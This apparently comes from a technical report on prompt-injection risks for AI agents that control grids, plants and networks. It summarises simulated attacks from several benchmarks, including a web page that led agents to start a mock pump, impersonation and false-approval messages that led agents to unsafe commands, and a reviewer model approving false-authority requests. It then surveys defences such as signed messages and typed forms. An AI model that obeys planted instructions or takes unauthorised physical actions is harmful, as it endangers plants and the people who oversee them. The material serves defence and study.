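Some problems are visible only to whoever oversees the shared system. Reid and colleagues describe grid agents that each draw a reasonable amount of capacity from the same transmission line and together overload it. A similar problem could arise on the solar feeder if two aggregators each requested 10 kilowatts. With either request alone, the voltage would stay at or below 1.05 per unit, but the two together could raise it to 1.06. Neither aggregator would know about the other's request, so the operator has to assess both requests together.

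In the third tier, no contract defines the terms and no central authority can remove a bad participant. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. An organisation can restrict its own agent to a narrow task with few tools, or deal only with agents that can prove they follow the same voluntary standards. The second option requires identity registers and reputation systems that are still immature.

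An organisation can also move into a higher tier without intending to. A web portal designed for people becomes part of a multi-agent system as soon as a customer has an agent fill in the forms. An agent that follows a link from a business partner may end up exchanging data with a service that no contract covers. Reid and colleagues recommend allowing connections only to approved services and treating any address in a message as information, not as an instruction to connect. The operator can apply both measures itself, even if the aggregator does nothing.

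## Tests of AI agents in simulated plants, grids and control rooms

Most of the experiments so far used email, web pages, databases and software projects. A few studies come closer to industrial control, but all those that tested message channels used simulated equipment. Their results apply only partly to a real plant, because a plant usually has protections that a simulation may lack. An interlock blocks a command unless certain conditions hold. For example, it can prevent a pump from starting while its inlet valve is closed. Protective relays and safety instrumented systems act when a reading becomes dangerous, whatever command caused it.

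These studies therefore mainly measure whether a message can make an agent issue a bad command. Whether the command would do harm depends on the plant.

### A nuclear control room run by language models

The most detailed test is *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which simulated the control room of a nuclear power plant. Five agents ran the plant. A senior reactor operator had final authority, two operators controlled the reactor side and the turbine side, a field operator carried out minor actions, and a safety adviser reviewed decisions. In each run, the same language model played all five roles.

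An attacker could send the team messages through four channels:

- notices, enquiries and work requests from outside the company
- messages from someone posing as management or maintenance staff
- vendor advisories and draft changes to procedures
- the output of a compromised auxiliary agent that the operators might consult

The attacker was also a language-model program. It could send up to ten messages in a session, and after each one it received a short summary of the effect. It could not change the plant directly or write to the channel the five operators used among themselves.

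The simulator tracks 14 quantities, such as coolant pressure and temperature. It uses these, along with alarms and equipment status, to determine the state of six critical safety functions, including control of the nuclear reaction and removal of heat from the core. An attack succeeded if the plant lost any of the six. Success therefore depends on the state of the simulated plant, and nobody has to judge whether an agent's reply sounds harmful.

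Lee and colleagues ran two versions of the test. In the first, the attacker wrote new messages for each model and adapted them during the session, with 574 valid sessions per model. In the second, they replayed 149 recorded sessions so that four models received identical messages.

| Model in all five roles | Safety function lost, fresh attacks | Safety function lost, replayed attacks | Replayed sessions that defeated only this model |
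|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.7% | 11.4% | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | – | 12.1% | 9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | – | 11.4% | 8 |

Recorded messages cannot respond to what the operators do, which probably explains part of the gap between fresh and replayed attacks. The replayed sessions were also a filtered selection, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 mini against fresh attacks but slightly better against replayed ones, so someone choosing between them on the replay figures alone could easily pick the model that did worse against fresh attacks.

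The auxiliary agent is the channel most like a message from an aggregator's agent. Fresh attacks that used it to seek a high-impact action succeeded in 28.1% of sessions with GPT-5.4 mini and 47.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Attackers who posed as the plant manager succeeded about as often, in 24.2% and 50.0% of sessions. Almost all the losses in the benchmark came within the first three messages, which leaves a monitor little time to detect a pattern.

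In 50 of the 149 replayed sessions, the attack worked on at least one model, but no attack worked on all four. In the prompt injection competition, by contrast, one group of near-identical attacks worked on nine models. A panel of the four control room models that acted only by unanimous consent would have stopped every attack in this set. Lee and colleagues treat that as an upper bound. A real panel would be slower and more expensive, and an attacker could adapt to it.

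The test also included ten optional safeguards, such as sender checks, a second approval for important actions and a limit on the number of messages. With all ten on, GPT-5.4 mini's loss rate against fresh attacks fell from 27.1% to 20.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5's went from 36.4% to 38.5%, so the safeguards did not help it, though the increase is too small to mean much. Lee and colleagues suggest that several of the safeguards work only if agents put their requests in a recognisable form, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 more often wrote ordinary prose.

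The safety adviser's effect varied even more. With the plant running normally and all safeguards on, adding the adviser cut GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the logs, the Haiku adviser approved many requests based on false authority, which the GPT adviser rejected. Each figure comes from 72 sessions with a single random seed, and Lee and colleagues want repeated runs before anyone relies on the size of these effects. Still, the results fit the earlier finding that having agents review each other's work does not reliably make a team safer.

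It is hard to say how much of this would happen in a real control room. The simulator is a simplified text model, so losing a safety function in it does not show that a real reactor's automatic protection would have failed. The AI models tested are also small, and an operator would presumably choose a stronger one.

Even without the optional safeguards, fixed rules classified every proposed action by its type, the equipment involved and the state of the plant. The rules blocked any attempt to bypass a safety system and sent higher-impact actions to a simple program that stood in for a human approver. The attacks still caused the plant to lose safety functions. These losses must have come from actions that the rules or the approver allowed, or from a failure to act, since half the settings began with a coolant leak that the team had to handle. Rules that check one action at a time can miss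 a harmful sequence of permitted actions.

### A web page that started a simulated pump

In a much simpler demonstration from November 2025, described in *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, the pseudonymous security blogger veganmosfet built a small agent and linked it through MCP to a mock SCADA system with a pump, a flow reading, a tank level and an alarm. The agent could fetch web pages, and it could also read and set values in the SCADA system. Its user asked it only to fetch or summarise a page, but someone else controlled the page's contents.

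All six models that veganmosfet tried switched on the pump. They ranged from a model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, to OpenAI's GPT-5. The same page worked on all four open-weight models. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each needed a different page, and GPT-5 took more effort. The models sent the command even though the agent's instructions were to prefer read-only actions and the tool's description included a warning that it controlled real industrial equipment.

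The demonstration includes no success rates, and veganmosfet notes that a reliable attack on GPT-5 would take more time. The agent also ran every tool call without asking for permission, so nothing checked the model's commands before they reached the pump. A real pump might have an interlock that keeps it from running dry, but the interlock would still let the pump start under normal conditions, even if nobody wanted it to.

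The set-up is similar to the engineer's laptop described earlier. veganmosfet recommends both removing the agent's write tools and disabling writes in the SCADA system itself.

### False approvals in network operations

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that help run computer networks. The agents read tickets, alerts, logs, vendor notes and chat messages, some of them from people with no authority over the network. These networks are IT rather than OT, but the material is similar to what California's grid operator receives with its outage requests.

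In each scenario, the agent received a task and one such text, then chose one of six mock tools. Most of the tools collected information or opened a ticket, while one changed the network's configuration. Of the 130 scenarios, 80 contained an attack. Three small open-weight models each ran the scenarios, which gave 240 attack cases.

Without a defence, the agents chose an unsafe action in 198 of 240 attack cases (82.5%). Blunt instructions to ignore policy worked in 67.5% of cases, and more plausible texts, such as a false claim that a manager had approved the change, worked in 97.5%. In 120 ordinary cases with no attack, the agents chose an unsafe action only twice, so the planted text clearly caused most of the unsafe actions.

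Shayoni and colleagues then compared several defences. They also tested some of these defences on 30 cases with a legitimate configuration change, because a defence that blocks everything would otherwise look perfect.

| Defence | Unsafe actions in attack cases | Legitimate changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 30 of 30 |
| Markers around the outside text | 18.3% | – |
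| Second check by the same model, without the outside text | 10.0% | – |
| No configuration changes at all | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Check against approval records, outside the model | 0.0% | 30 of 30 |

Models varied widely around the averages. With safety instructions in the prompt, Llama 3.1 chose an unsafe action in 3.8% of attack cases and Qwen 2.5 in 63.8%. Blocking all configuration changes still left unsafe actions in 5% of cases, because the agents could reveal sensitive details of the network's layout.

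The check against approval records allowed a change only if a separate system listed it as approved for that device and maintenance window. Its perfect score is partly due to the test's design, because none of the attack cases had a valid record, and Shayoni and colleagues assumed that attackers could not alter the records.

The 82.5% figure should not be applied to a modern control agent, because the models tested have 7 or 8 billion parameters and are several generations old, and each had to choose an action after reading a single text. The comparison of defences is more useful because it shows how much an operator can gain by keeping proof of approval out of the text the agent reads.

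For the solar request, however, such a check could confirm only that an engineer had authorised releasing particular units, not that releasing them was safe.

### Robots that share one prompt

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) studies attacks on robots in a simulated household kitchen. GPT-4o mini chose the robots' actions for tasks such as putting food in the fridge. An attacker could alter the assigned task or place text where a robot would read it. The attacker's goal was to make the robots either break two objects or shut a knife in the microwave.

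The attack achieved at least part of its goal in 54 of 80 runs with one robot. In ten of those 54, the robot also finished its assigned work, so a supervisor who checked only whether the job was done would have missed the attack. In another 20 runs, the robot neither caused the intended harm nor did its job, which in a plant would be a loss of availability.

Longer sequences of actions were harder to cause. When the text was in the robot's surroundings, three types of attack completed an average of 63% of the steps needed to break the objects but only 15% of the four steps in the knife task. This is somewhat reassuring for processes in which harm takes a series of correct moves, but in the solar request a single approval is enough to cause harm.

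The experiments with several robots are the most relevant to a control agent. When planted text appeared only in the first robot's observations, the second robot took harmful actions in all five runs. Planted text in the second robot's observations never affected the first. A single call to the model chose both robots' actions in a fixed order, without any messages between them, and the planted text came before the second robot's part of the prompt.

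Nagaraja and colleagues repeated the test with a separate call for each robot. The second robot took harmful actions in three of five runs with a shared call and in none with separate calls. A modified attack still succeeded once in five runs, through a memory that the robots shared.

The test used a simulated kitchen, one older model and five runs per setting, so its percentages are weak evidence about a plant. The simulator also carried out nearly every harmful action the model attempted, so it had no real equivalent of an interlock. But the mechanism does not depend on the kitchen setting. If the distribution operator puts the aggregator's request into one prompt with readings from several feeders and asks the model for decisions on all of them, the request could influence decisions about equipment the aggregator never mentioned. Nagaraja and colleagues recommend separate calls, and where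 a shared prompt is unavoidable, they suggest putting agents that handle untrusted text last.

### A grid test with newer models, and a government testbed

In the test closest to the solar request, Xia's simulated grid, attacks succeeded much less often than in NetInjectBench. When readings were falsified, a note from the aggregator led Claude Haiku 5.5 to approve two of 29 unsafe requests and Sonnet 5.5 to approve one, while Opus 5.5 approved none. The newer models probably explain some of the difference, but the agents in Xia's test also had meters they could consult, and the tasks and attacks were different, so comparing the two studies can't show how much each factor contributed.

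The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and operational technology (OT). The department's cybersecurity office, CESER, developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Stormbreaker extends Mjölnir, a testbed for AI models that support energy operations and planning, which the department had announced three months earlier in *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

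Stormbreaker offers two test methods. Configuration transfer changes one or more parts of a system, such as its instructions, tools or environment, and measures the effect. Limit discovery makes a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. Using configuration transfer, a distribution operator could send its agent the same solar request first as a document and then as a message from another agent, keeping everything else unchanged. The operator could also remove the agent's write tool and repeat the request.

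The nuclear control room results are a good reason to test this way, because a safeguard that helped one model did nothing for another. An operator therefore has to test the combination of model and safeguard it plans to use. The department's July announcement gives no results, and Stormbreaker's existence is not evidence about message channels.

### Real incidents and AI-assisted intruders

None of the studies in this section documents a real incident in which a message to an AI agent changed a physical process. That is weak evidence of safety, because the studies are experiments, not surveys of what has happened in plants. At California's grid operator, a misleading message would have to persuade both the agents and the staff before it affected equipment. Incidents might also be hard to recognise because of the gaps in utilities' records that Wilden's expert described. There is therefore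 no measured rate of such incidents in operating plants, and the simulations cannot provide one.

Other tests examine AI as a tool for attackers. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents network access to four commercial PLCs that controlled simulated processes and assigned them a harmful objective. The agents held the process in the harmful state for the required 30 seconds in 75 of 240 runs. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and got from a compromised network perimeter to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a report that Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against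 PLCs used by water utilities. In all this work, the person directing the AI intends the harm, so the results do not measure how often an outside message would mislead an operator's own agent.

In another 62 PLCBench runs, the agents changed a value that the process used but did not sustain the harmful condition. Some of the simulated processes had control loops or protective functions that worked against the change, for example by forcing cooling when the temperature rose too high. Such safeguards would often work against a bad command from a misled control agent too.

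Fewer protections would apply to the solar request, because the export limit it asks the operator to lift is one of them. The inverters might still limit the danger to equipment by disconnecting automatically, but the operator would then lose the power it was trying to accept.

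## Proving which agent sent a message

Some attackers in the simulated nuclear control room succeeded by posing as the plant manager. The solar operator can make this kind of impersonation much harder by using cryptography to verify which program sent a message, however convincing the message seems, though this can't show whether the request is sound.

### From a key pair to a permission

Authentication starts with a key pair. The aggregator's software generates two linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) explains that secure digital communication relies on such keys to encrypt data and to authenticate the sender and recipient. To sign the solar request, the software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the message, and combines it with the private key:

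signature = Sign(private key, hash(message))

Verify(public key, hash(message), signature) = valid or invalid

If someone changes 10 kilowatts to 40 in a signed message on its way, the hash changes and verification fails. Without the sender's private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for the altered message.

The operator also needs to know whose public key it has. A certificate authority, an organisation that both sides trust, can issue a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to the aggregator's agent until a certain date. If only two companies are involved, the operator could be the authority and issue the certificate when they sign the connection agreement.

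The two programs then open a connection using mutual TLS, in which each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key before any message passes. The operator learns who is calling, and the aggregator learns that it has reached the real operator. By contrast, a secure website normally proves its identity to visitors without requiring them to prove theirs.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend mutual TLS for every call between agents. They say it ensures non-repudiation, meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message, but this overstates what TLS does. TLS protects the traffic with keys that both ends share, so the operator's record of a session does not prove to anyone else what the aggregator sent. A signature on the message itself is much better evidence, and it stays with the message if the TLS connection ends at a gateway and other software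 forwards the request.

A signed request can still cause trouble if someone records it and sends it again. Suppose the aggregator's agent asks at noon for more export, and an intruder resends the same message at two o'clock, when the voltage is higher. The signature is still valid, so the aggregator should include the time and a unique number in the text that it signs. The operator can then reject any message that is more than, say, a minute old, or that repeats a number received within that minute. Both companies need reasonably accurate clocks.

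A certificate identifies the sender, but the operator may not have agreed to deal with that sender. The agencies recommend that organisations keep a trusted registry linking each agent's identity to its authorised roles, and refuse any agent or key not listed in it. The operator's registry might allow the aggregator's agent only to request export changes on one feeder.

The last requirement is permission for this particular action. Many systems handle it with OAuth, a standard under which an authorisation server issues a token, a digital pass that a program presents with its request. Tokens often carry broad permissions, such as "change export limits". NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, points to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which supports much narrower permissions. A token could then allow an extra 5 kilowatts at each of four named units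 until 16:00.

The operator has to check that permission every time. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company reviews a customer support agent's access only at start-up. An attacker later compromises a scheduling component, and the agent still relies on that review when it uses sensitive account functions.

### How the aggregator proves it acts for the solar owners

The aggregator owns none of the panels, so its authority to make requests comes from their owners. Each owner might let the aggregator raise export by up to 10 kilowatts until the end of a yearly contract. The aggregator might then let its agent request up to 5 kilowatts per unit, for four units, until 16:00 today. The agent may request only what both grants allow, which is 5 kilowatts per unit and 20 kilowatts in total, until the earlier of the two expiry times.

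A delegation should never add rights. NIST describes work on Transaction Tokens, which would carry information about a permission through a chain of people and agents and help ensure that the permission narrows along the way. The May 2026 guidance recommends that agents not start an unapproved delegation unless it has an explicit expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants. With that record, the operator could trace a request from the agent through the aggregator to four named owners.

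How much the chain proves depends on who collected the owners' consent. Under OAuth's usual procedure, which MCP also uses, a person approves access on a web page run by the authorisation server. If the operator ran that server, it would have direct evidence that an owner agreed, but if the aggregator ran it, the operator could verify only that the aggregator says the owners agreed. That is weaker proof, though it may be acceptable under a contract with penalties for false claims.

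Asking owners to approve every request may not help. NIST warns about consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" without thinking. An owner who had to approve each request on sunny days would probably stop reading them, so one approval with tight limits makes more sense.

Tokens can also be stolen. Anyone who obtains an ordinary OAuth token, known as a bearer token, can use it, and NIST says such tokens do not prove identity. An extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties the token to a key pair, so a thief would also need the private key.

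The owners can let the aggregator manage their panels, but they cannot authorise a higher voltage on a line they share with their neighbours. Even perfect proof of the owners' consent therefore shows only that the aggregator may ask for the higher voltage, and the operator still has to decide whether to allow it.

### How the main proposals compare

Several proposals cover parts of this process, and most of them can work together.

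A2A's main addition is the signed Agent Card. The publisher puts the card into a standard form, with fixed rules for spacing and field order, and signs the result (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Anyone who reads the card can check the signature with the publisher's public key. This check protects against someone copying the card and changing only the address so that requests go to an impostor.

In the solar request, however, the aggregator's agent is the caller, so the card belongs to the operator. The signature protects the aggregator from a false operator but does not identify the caller to the operator. A2A identifies callers through existing methods listed on the card, such as OAuth tokens and mutual TLS. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), version 1.0 requires a permission check on every operation and limits task listings to those the caller is allowed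 to see. This would prevent one aggregator from looking through another's requests.

Signing is optional, and *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that each organisation needs its own policy on which signers to accept and what to do when a key is revoked. A2A has no standard registry, so the operator would have to build or buy one. Ghumare cites a case in which the descriptions inside a card injected instructions into the prompt of the agent reading it. Signing such a card would show who published it but would not remove the instructions.

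A2A usefully lets an agent pause a task until it receives authorisation, and the agent at the other end can pass the authorisation request on. If one owner's approval had lapsed, the operator's agent could pause the solar request while the aggregator contacted the owner. Pausing the task does not grant authorisation, and a credential supplied during the pause does not automatically cover later messages on the same task.

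The Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules would apply if the operator offered its export limits as a tool that the aggregator's agent could call. The July revision of *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) follows the draft OAuth 2.1 standard, and authorisation is still optional. Servers that implement it must reject tokens issued for any other server, and they return different errors for an invalid token and for insufficient permission. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) attributes the stricter rules to earlier failures, including confused deputies and confusion over which server a token was for.

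These rules don't cover MCP servers that communicate with a program on the same machine through standard input and output. Such servers take credentials from their environment, and on an engineer's laptop those could be the engineer's own. NIST warns that an agent with a user's local account can impersonate that user, so the logs may not show whether the user or the agent changed a setting.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) issues cryptographic identities to workloads, meaning running programs. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by people from companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, proposes treating an AI agent as another workload. According to API Evangelist's summary, which has the same title, each agent gets exactly one identifier, which may be a SPIFFE one, and short-lived credentials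 issued on evidence about the program. The agent authenticates through mutual TLS or signed messages, and OAuth handles delegation. The design is attractive because companies already use most of these parts.

Not everyone agrees that existing workflows are enough. Another draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, extends OAuth with new workflows for agents. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several existing extensions to cover identity across companies, evidence of a user's consent and delegation through several steps. That is close to what the solar request needs, but it is an individual draft. According to its work programme, the IETF's OAuth group is still developing delegation to automated agents, including agents that act across several organisations' systems.

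NIST is also at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards could work for agents. They asked for advice on basic questions, including how an agent should prove its authority to act and how to trace an action back to a person's approval. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's suggested uses are office work, security and software development inside one enterprise, and it would initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources. Its results may therefore help the operator manage its own agent before they help with the aggregator's.

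| Proposal | What it offers for the solar request | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed A2A cards (Ghumare) | Shows the aggregator that the operator's card is unaltered | Part of version 1.0, optional |
| MCP authorisation (Model Context Protocol) | Limits a token to one server and a set of permissions | Revised in July, optional |
| SPIFFE (Booth and colleagues) | Identifies the program that is running | Available now |
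| Agents as workloads (Kasselman and colleagues) | Combines program identity with OAuth delegation | An IETF working group has adopted it; still a draft |
| Delegation across companies (IETF) | Would show that the agent acts for named owners | In development, with competing drafts |
| NIST demonstration project | Practical instructions for enterprises | Planned; comments still open |

The adopted draft by Kasselman and colleagues continues under a new name. NIST's project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies have yet to fill. An operator and an aggregator could connect today using certificates, mutual TLS and OAuth, but they would have to agree on the delegation format themselves.

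### Authentication on industrial equipment

Some industrial protocols have their own authentication. In OPC UA, each application has a certificate and a list of the certificates it trusts. DNP3, which many utilities use between control centres and remote sites, has an option called Secure Authentication, which lets a device challenge the sender of a command to prove that it holds the right key. The IEC 62351 standards add security to several power-system protocols, including ICCP, which links control centres.

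MeriTalk quotes CISA as saying that secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades. Many plants still use the old versions, which let anyone who reaches the network impersonate a device or alter a command. CISA interviewed operators in energy, water, transport, chemicals and food to find out why, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports the main reasons.

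Cost came up as a primary barrier to secure communication. Upgrading a component to support it can cost as much as the original component, sometimes plus licence fees. Operators often preferred to spend the money on segmentation and monitoring, which they found more predictable.

Signatures may also be too slow for some messages. IEC 61850, a standard for substations, allows certain protection messages at most 3 milliseconds end to end, and an old device might take longer than that to process a signature. A few extra milliseconds don't matter for the solar request, because the requested change lasts for hours.

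Somebody also has to issue certificates, renew them and cancel them when a key leaks. Most of the operators found this difficult and needed outside help. Responsibility was often unclear because one team ran the field devices while another managed the certificates. Operators feared that an expired certificate could cause a device to drop a critical safety message. Some considered ignoring expiry dates at first and enforcing them later.

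A remote station that is often offline and checks certificates against a stored list may keep accepting a key that the operator has cancelled until it receives a new list. Certificates that expire after a few hours would shorten that period, but the station would need a connection to renew them.

Many operators instead "wrap" old equipment by putting a gateway in front of it. The gateway authenticates traffic between network segments, and the devices behind it keep their old protocol. The solar operator could verify the aggregator's signature at the gateway and then send the new limit, unsigned, to an old controller. An intruder behind the gateway could send the controller the same command without the aggregator's key.

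The identity measures in the May 2026 guidance assume more modern equipment. Besides mutual TLS and a registry, the agencies recommend:

- a separate identity for each agent, with its own keys or certificates
- signed commands, and fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call
- credentials that expire when the job is complete
- a central component that checks identity and permission for each request
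- proof that an agent is running the expected, unmodified code

Frequent renewal worries plant operators, but the solar operator can apply different rules on each side of its control agent. If the aggregator's certificate expires, the operator can refuse the request and leave the existing limits in place, which costs the owners some income. Inside the plant, refusing a message could be dangerous. A buyers' guide on the website of IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, recommends products whose certificates "fail loudly" on expiry but let critical processes continue. The operator could enforce expiry strictly on the aggregator's connection and use alarms inside the plant, which would be consistent with both pieces of advice.

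### A valid signature from a redirected agent

Suppose the aggregator's agent reads planted text on a market website, and the text leads it to request the largest increase its permission allows. The aggregator's software signs the message as usual. The operator's checks all work correctly, and the message passes them.

| Check that passes | What the operator knows | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
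| Signature | Someone with access to the agent's private key signed this exact message | What led the agent to write it |
| Certificate and registry | The key belongs to an agent the operator has admitted | Whether anyone has redirected the agent or stolen its key |
| Time and unique number | The message is not an old one sent again | Whether the figures in it are up to date |
| Permission and delegation | The aggregator may request this change for these owners | Whether the feeder can take the power |

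Requiring proof that the agent runs unmodified code can expose a replaced program, but it would not reveal prompt injection, which changes what an agent does without changing its code.

The aggregator can reduce the risk by keeping the private key away from the language model. *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)* (Bu, 2026), a mailing-list comment on the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues, recommends separating the component that uses credentials from the one that plans in natural language. If an injection misleads the planning component, the credential component can still enforce a narrower policy. In the solar example, it could refuse to sign a request for more units than the aggregator manages on that feeder. It would still sign a harmful request that fell within the policy. The operator would also need a contract or an audit to know that the two components were separate.

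An agent redirected in this way is a confused deputy. The author of the planted text has no right to ask for more export, but the aggregator's agent does, and it uses that right on the author's behalf. The same thing can happen at the next step. The aggregator cannot change an export limit, but the operator's control agent may be able to, and a persuasive message could lead it to make the change.

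A scenario in the May 2026 guidance shows how ordinary permission checks can miss an unauthorized request. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install an update and clear the firewall's logs, and it does both. The system should have checked whether the insider was allowed to delete the logs, but it checked the agent's permissions instead.

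The usual remedy is to keep the original requester's authority attached to the request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) deals with a narrower version of the problem, in which an attacker uses a server that relays requests to another company's service to gain access the user never approved. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server to forward the token it received, so the server needs a separate token for the next service. If that token names only the server, the next service cannot identify the original requester. OAuth's token exchange can address this by issuing a token that identifies both the requester and the agent acting for it.

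For the solar request, a token naming the aggregator would let the export-limit software refuse changes to units outside the aggregator's contract, even if the control agent asked for them. The token would not be enough to approve a change to units inside the contract, because the aggregator only has the right to request one. Another check has to determine whether the change is safe.

Authentication could make a redirected agent more persuasive. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, authenticated approval swayed a model without helping it tell true claims from false ones. The operator could reduce this effect by checking identity in ordinary software and giving the model only the request, without labeling the sender as verified.

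### What authentication still gains

Authentication greatly reduces the number of parties that can send anything to the control agent. An attacker who could otherwise try an injection just by finding the agent's address must instead steal an admitted agent's key or mislead an admitted agent into passing something on. An attacker who misleads an agent this way usually doesn't see the reply. In comments to NIST, the digital identity company SpruceID says that even after an injection succeeds, limits on an agent's permissions restrict what the agent can do, and cryptographic records still trace its actions to a responsible party.

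Proving which agent sent a message also lets the operator limit repeated attempts, one of which can eventually succeed even when each has little chance. A cap on each sender's requests works only if a blocked sender cannot come back under a new name. A cap on ordinary requests would need to be loose enough for a busy, honest aggregator, so it would work best alongside a lower limit on messages that fail other checks.

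An operator that suspects an agent can delete its registry entry and refuse its next request. This works much better if every agent has its own key. If an aggregator ran ten agents on one shared key, the operator could not tell which had sent a bad request and would have to block all ten. Tokens already issued may remain valid until they expire unless the operator checks each request against the registry. This is one reason the agencies want a fresh decision on each request.

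Finally, a signed request gives investigators a starting point because it identifies the aggregator's agent, though not who wrote the text that misled it. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes records that connect what a user intended with the delegation, the authorisation and the action that followed. To find the planted text, investigators would also need the aggregator's record of what its agent had read that morning. The operator can count on getting that record only if the contract requires the aggregator to keep it and hand it over.

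## Limiting what a message may contain

After confirming that a request comes from the aggregator's agent, the operator still has to decide how to handle its contents. It can restrict messages to a form that the aggregator fills in and ordinary software checks. If the operator still wants a model to read prose, it can limit the effects that prose can have. The stricter designs have stopped almost every attack in published tests, but many also stop the agent from finishing much of its ordinary work.

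### The solar request as a typed message

The aggregator's request might read like this in prose: "Four of our customers on the east branch are losing output today. Please raise their export limits by 5 kilowatts each from noon until four. The feeder has room. If that is too much, we could take half now and the rest after two."

A typed message consists only of predefined fields, each with a fixed type, unit and permitted range. The table shows the same request as a typed message, assuming the aggregator manages 20 units on this feeder.

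| Field and value | Rule | What the rule rejects | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request type: raise limit | One of three: raise, lower, cancel | Any other action, such as changing the voltage regulator's set point | Requests the designers did not foresee |
| Units: 3, 7, 8, 12 | One to five different numbers from the aggregator's list | Other companies' units, text in place of a number | Descriptions such as "the east branch" |
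| Added export per unit: 5.0 kW | 0.5 to 10, in steps of 0.5 | Negative or huge figures, "as much as possible" | The offer to take half |
| Start: 12:00 | A quarter-hour today, local time | Past times, "when the cloud clears" | Conditions on the start |
| End: 16:00 | A later quarter-hour today | Open-ended requests | The offer to wait until two for the rest |
| Reason code: 2 (lost output) | One of four codes | Explanations, assurances and advice | The claim that the feeder has room |

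The message has no field for the false assurance about the feeder, but it also has none for the honest offer to accept half. The operator could allow that offer by adding a field for the smallest acceptable increase. Each new field needs a rule and a definition that both companies share, which is why the kilowatt field has "per unit" in its name. Unforeseen problems, such as an overheating inverter, need to be reported another way, perhaps by a phone call to the control room.

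The rules leave very little room for hidden content. They allow about 24 billion different messages, while there are more than 200 billion possible strings of eight lower-case letters. More importantly, each value has one fixed meaning, and ordinary software can act on it without a language model.

A closed list can also limit an agent's actions. Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, built agents that help defend a gateway for internet-connected devices. The agents can propose only combinations of ten listed security measures. Fixed code makes the final selection and rejects combinations that conflict or exceed the gateway's computing budget. In runs of 500 and 1,000 decisions on replayed attack traffic, no conflicting combination took effect, although manipulated traffic could still influence which of the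 ten measures the agents proposed. The solar operator could restrict its agent to three outputs: recommend, refuse, or refer to an engineer.

### Full recognition before any action

The typed message follows a principle from language-theoretic security, an approach to software design that treats every input format as a formal language, a set of valid messages that a grammar defines exactly. A separate piece of code, the recogniser, checks the whole input against the grammar before any other code uses it. It rejects any message that doesn't match and does not try to repair it. Many security flaws come from programs that act on an input while still checking it. By the time such a program finds a malformed field, it may already have acted on earlier ones.

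The grammar has to be simple, because some formats are so expressive that no program can decide in every case whether an input is valid. A simple grammar also lets engineers prove that the sender's software and the receiver's accept exactly the same messages. For many complex kinds of grammar, no general method of proving this can exist. Both tasks are easy for the solar format because its valid messages form a finite set.

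Free text cannot meet this standard. Nobody has a grammar that accepts every useful English sentence and rejects every sentence that might redirect a model. The receiving language model accepts any text as input, and the effect of a sentence depends on the model and on everything else in its context. A recogniser could check that a note is under 200 characters and contains only ordinary letters, but a hostile instruction could pass both checks.

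### A reader without tools

Some messages will arrive as prose whatever the operator prefers, like the notes attached to California's outage requests. Willison proposed in 2023 to split the work between two models, one that reads outside text and has no tools, and one that has the tools and never sees the text. For the solar request, the steps would be:

1. The operator's software gives the reading model the aggregator's prose and a blank form.
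2. The reading model fills in the fields.
3. Ordinary software checks every field and rejects the form if one breaks a rule.
4. The acting model receives the completed form and chooses the next step, such as requesting a voltage calculation.

If the acting model only has to pass some text along, it does not need to see that text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a variant in which the reader's answer goes into a named variable, and the acting model can pass that variable to a tool without seeing its contents.

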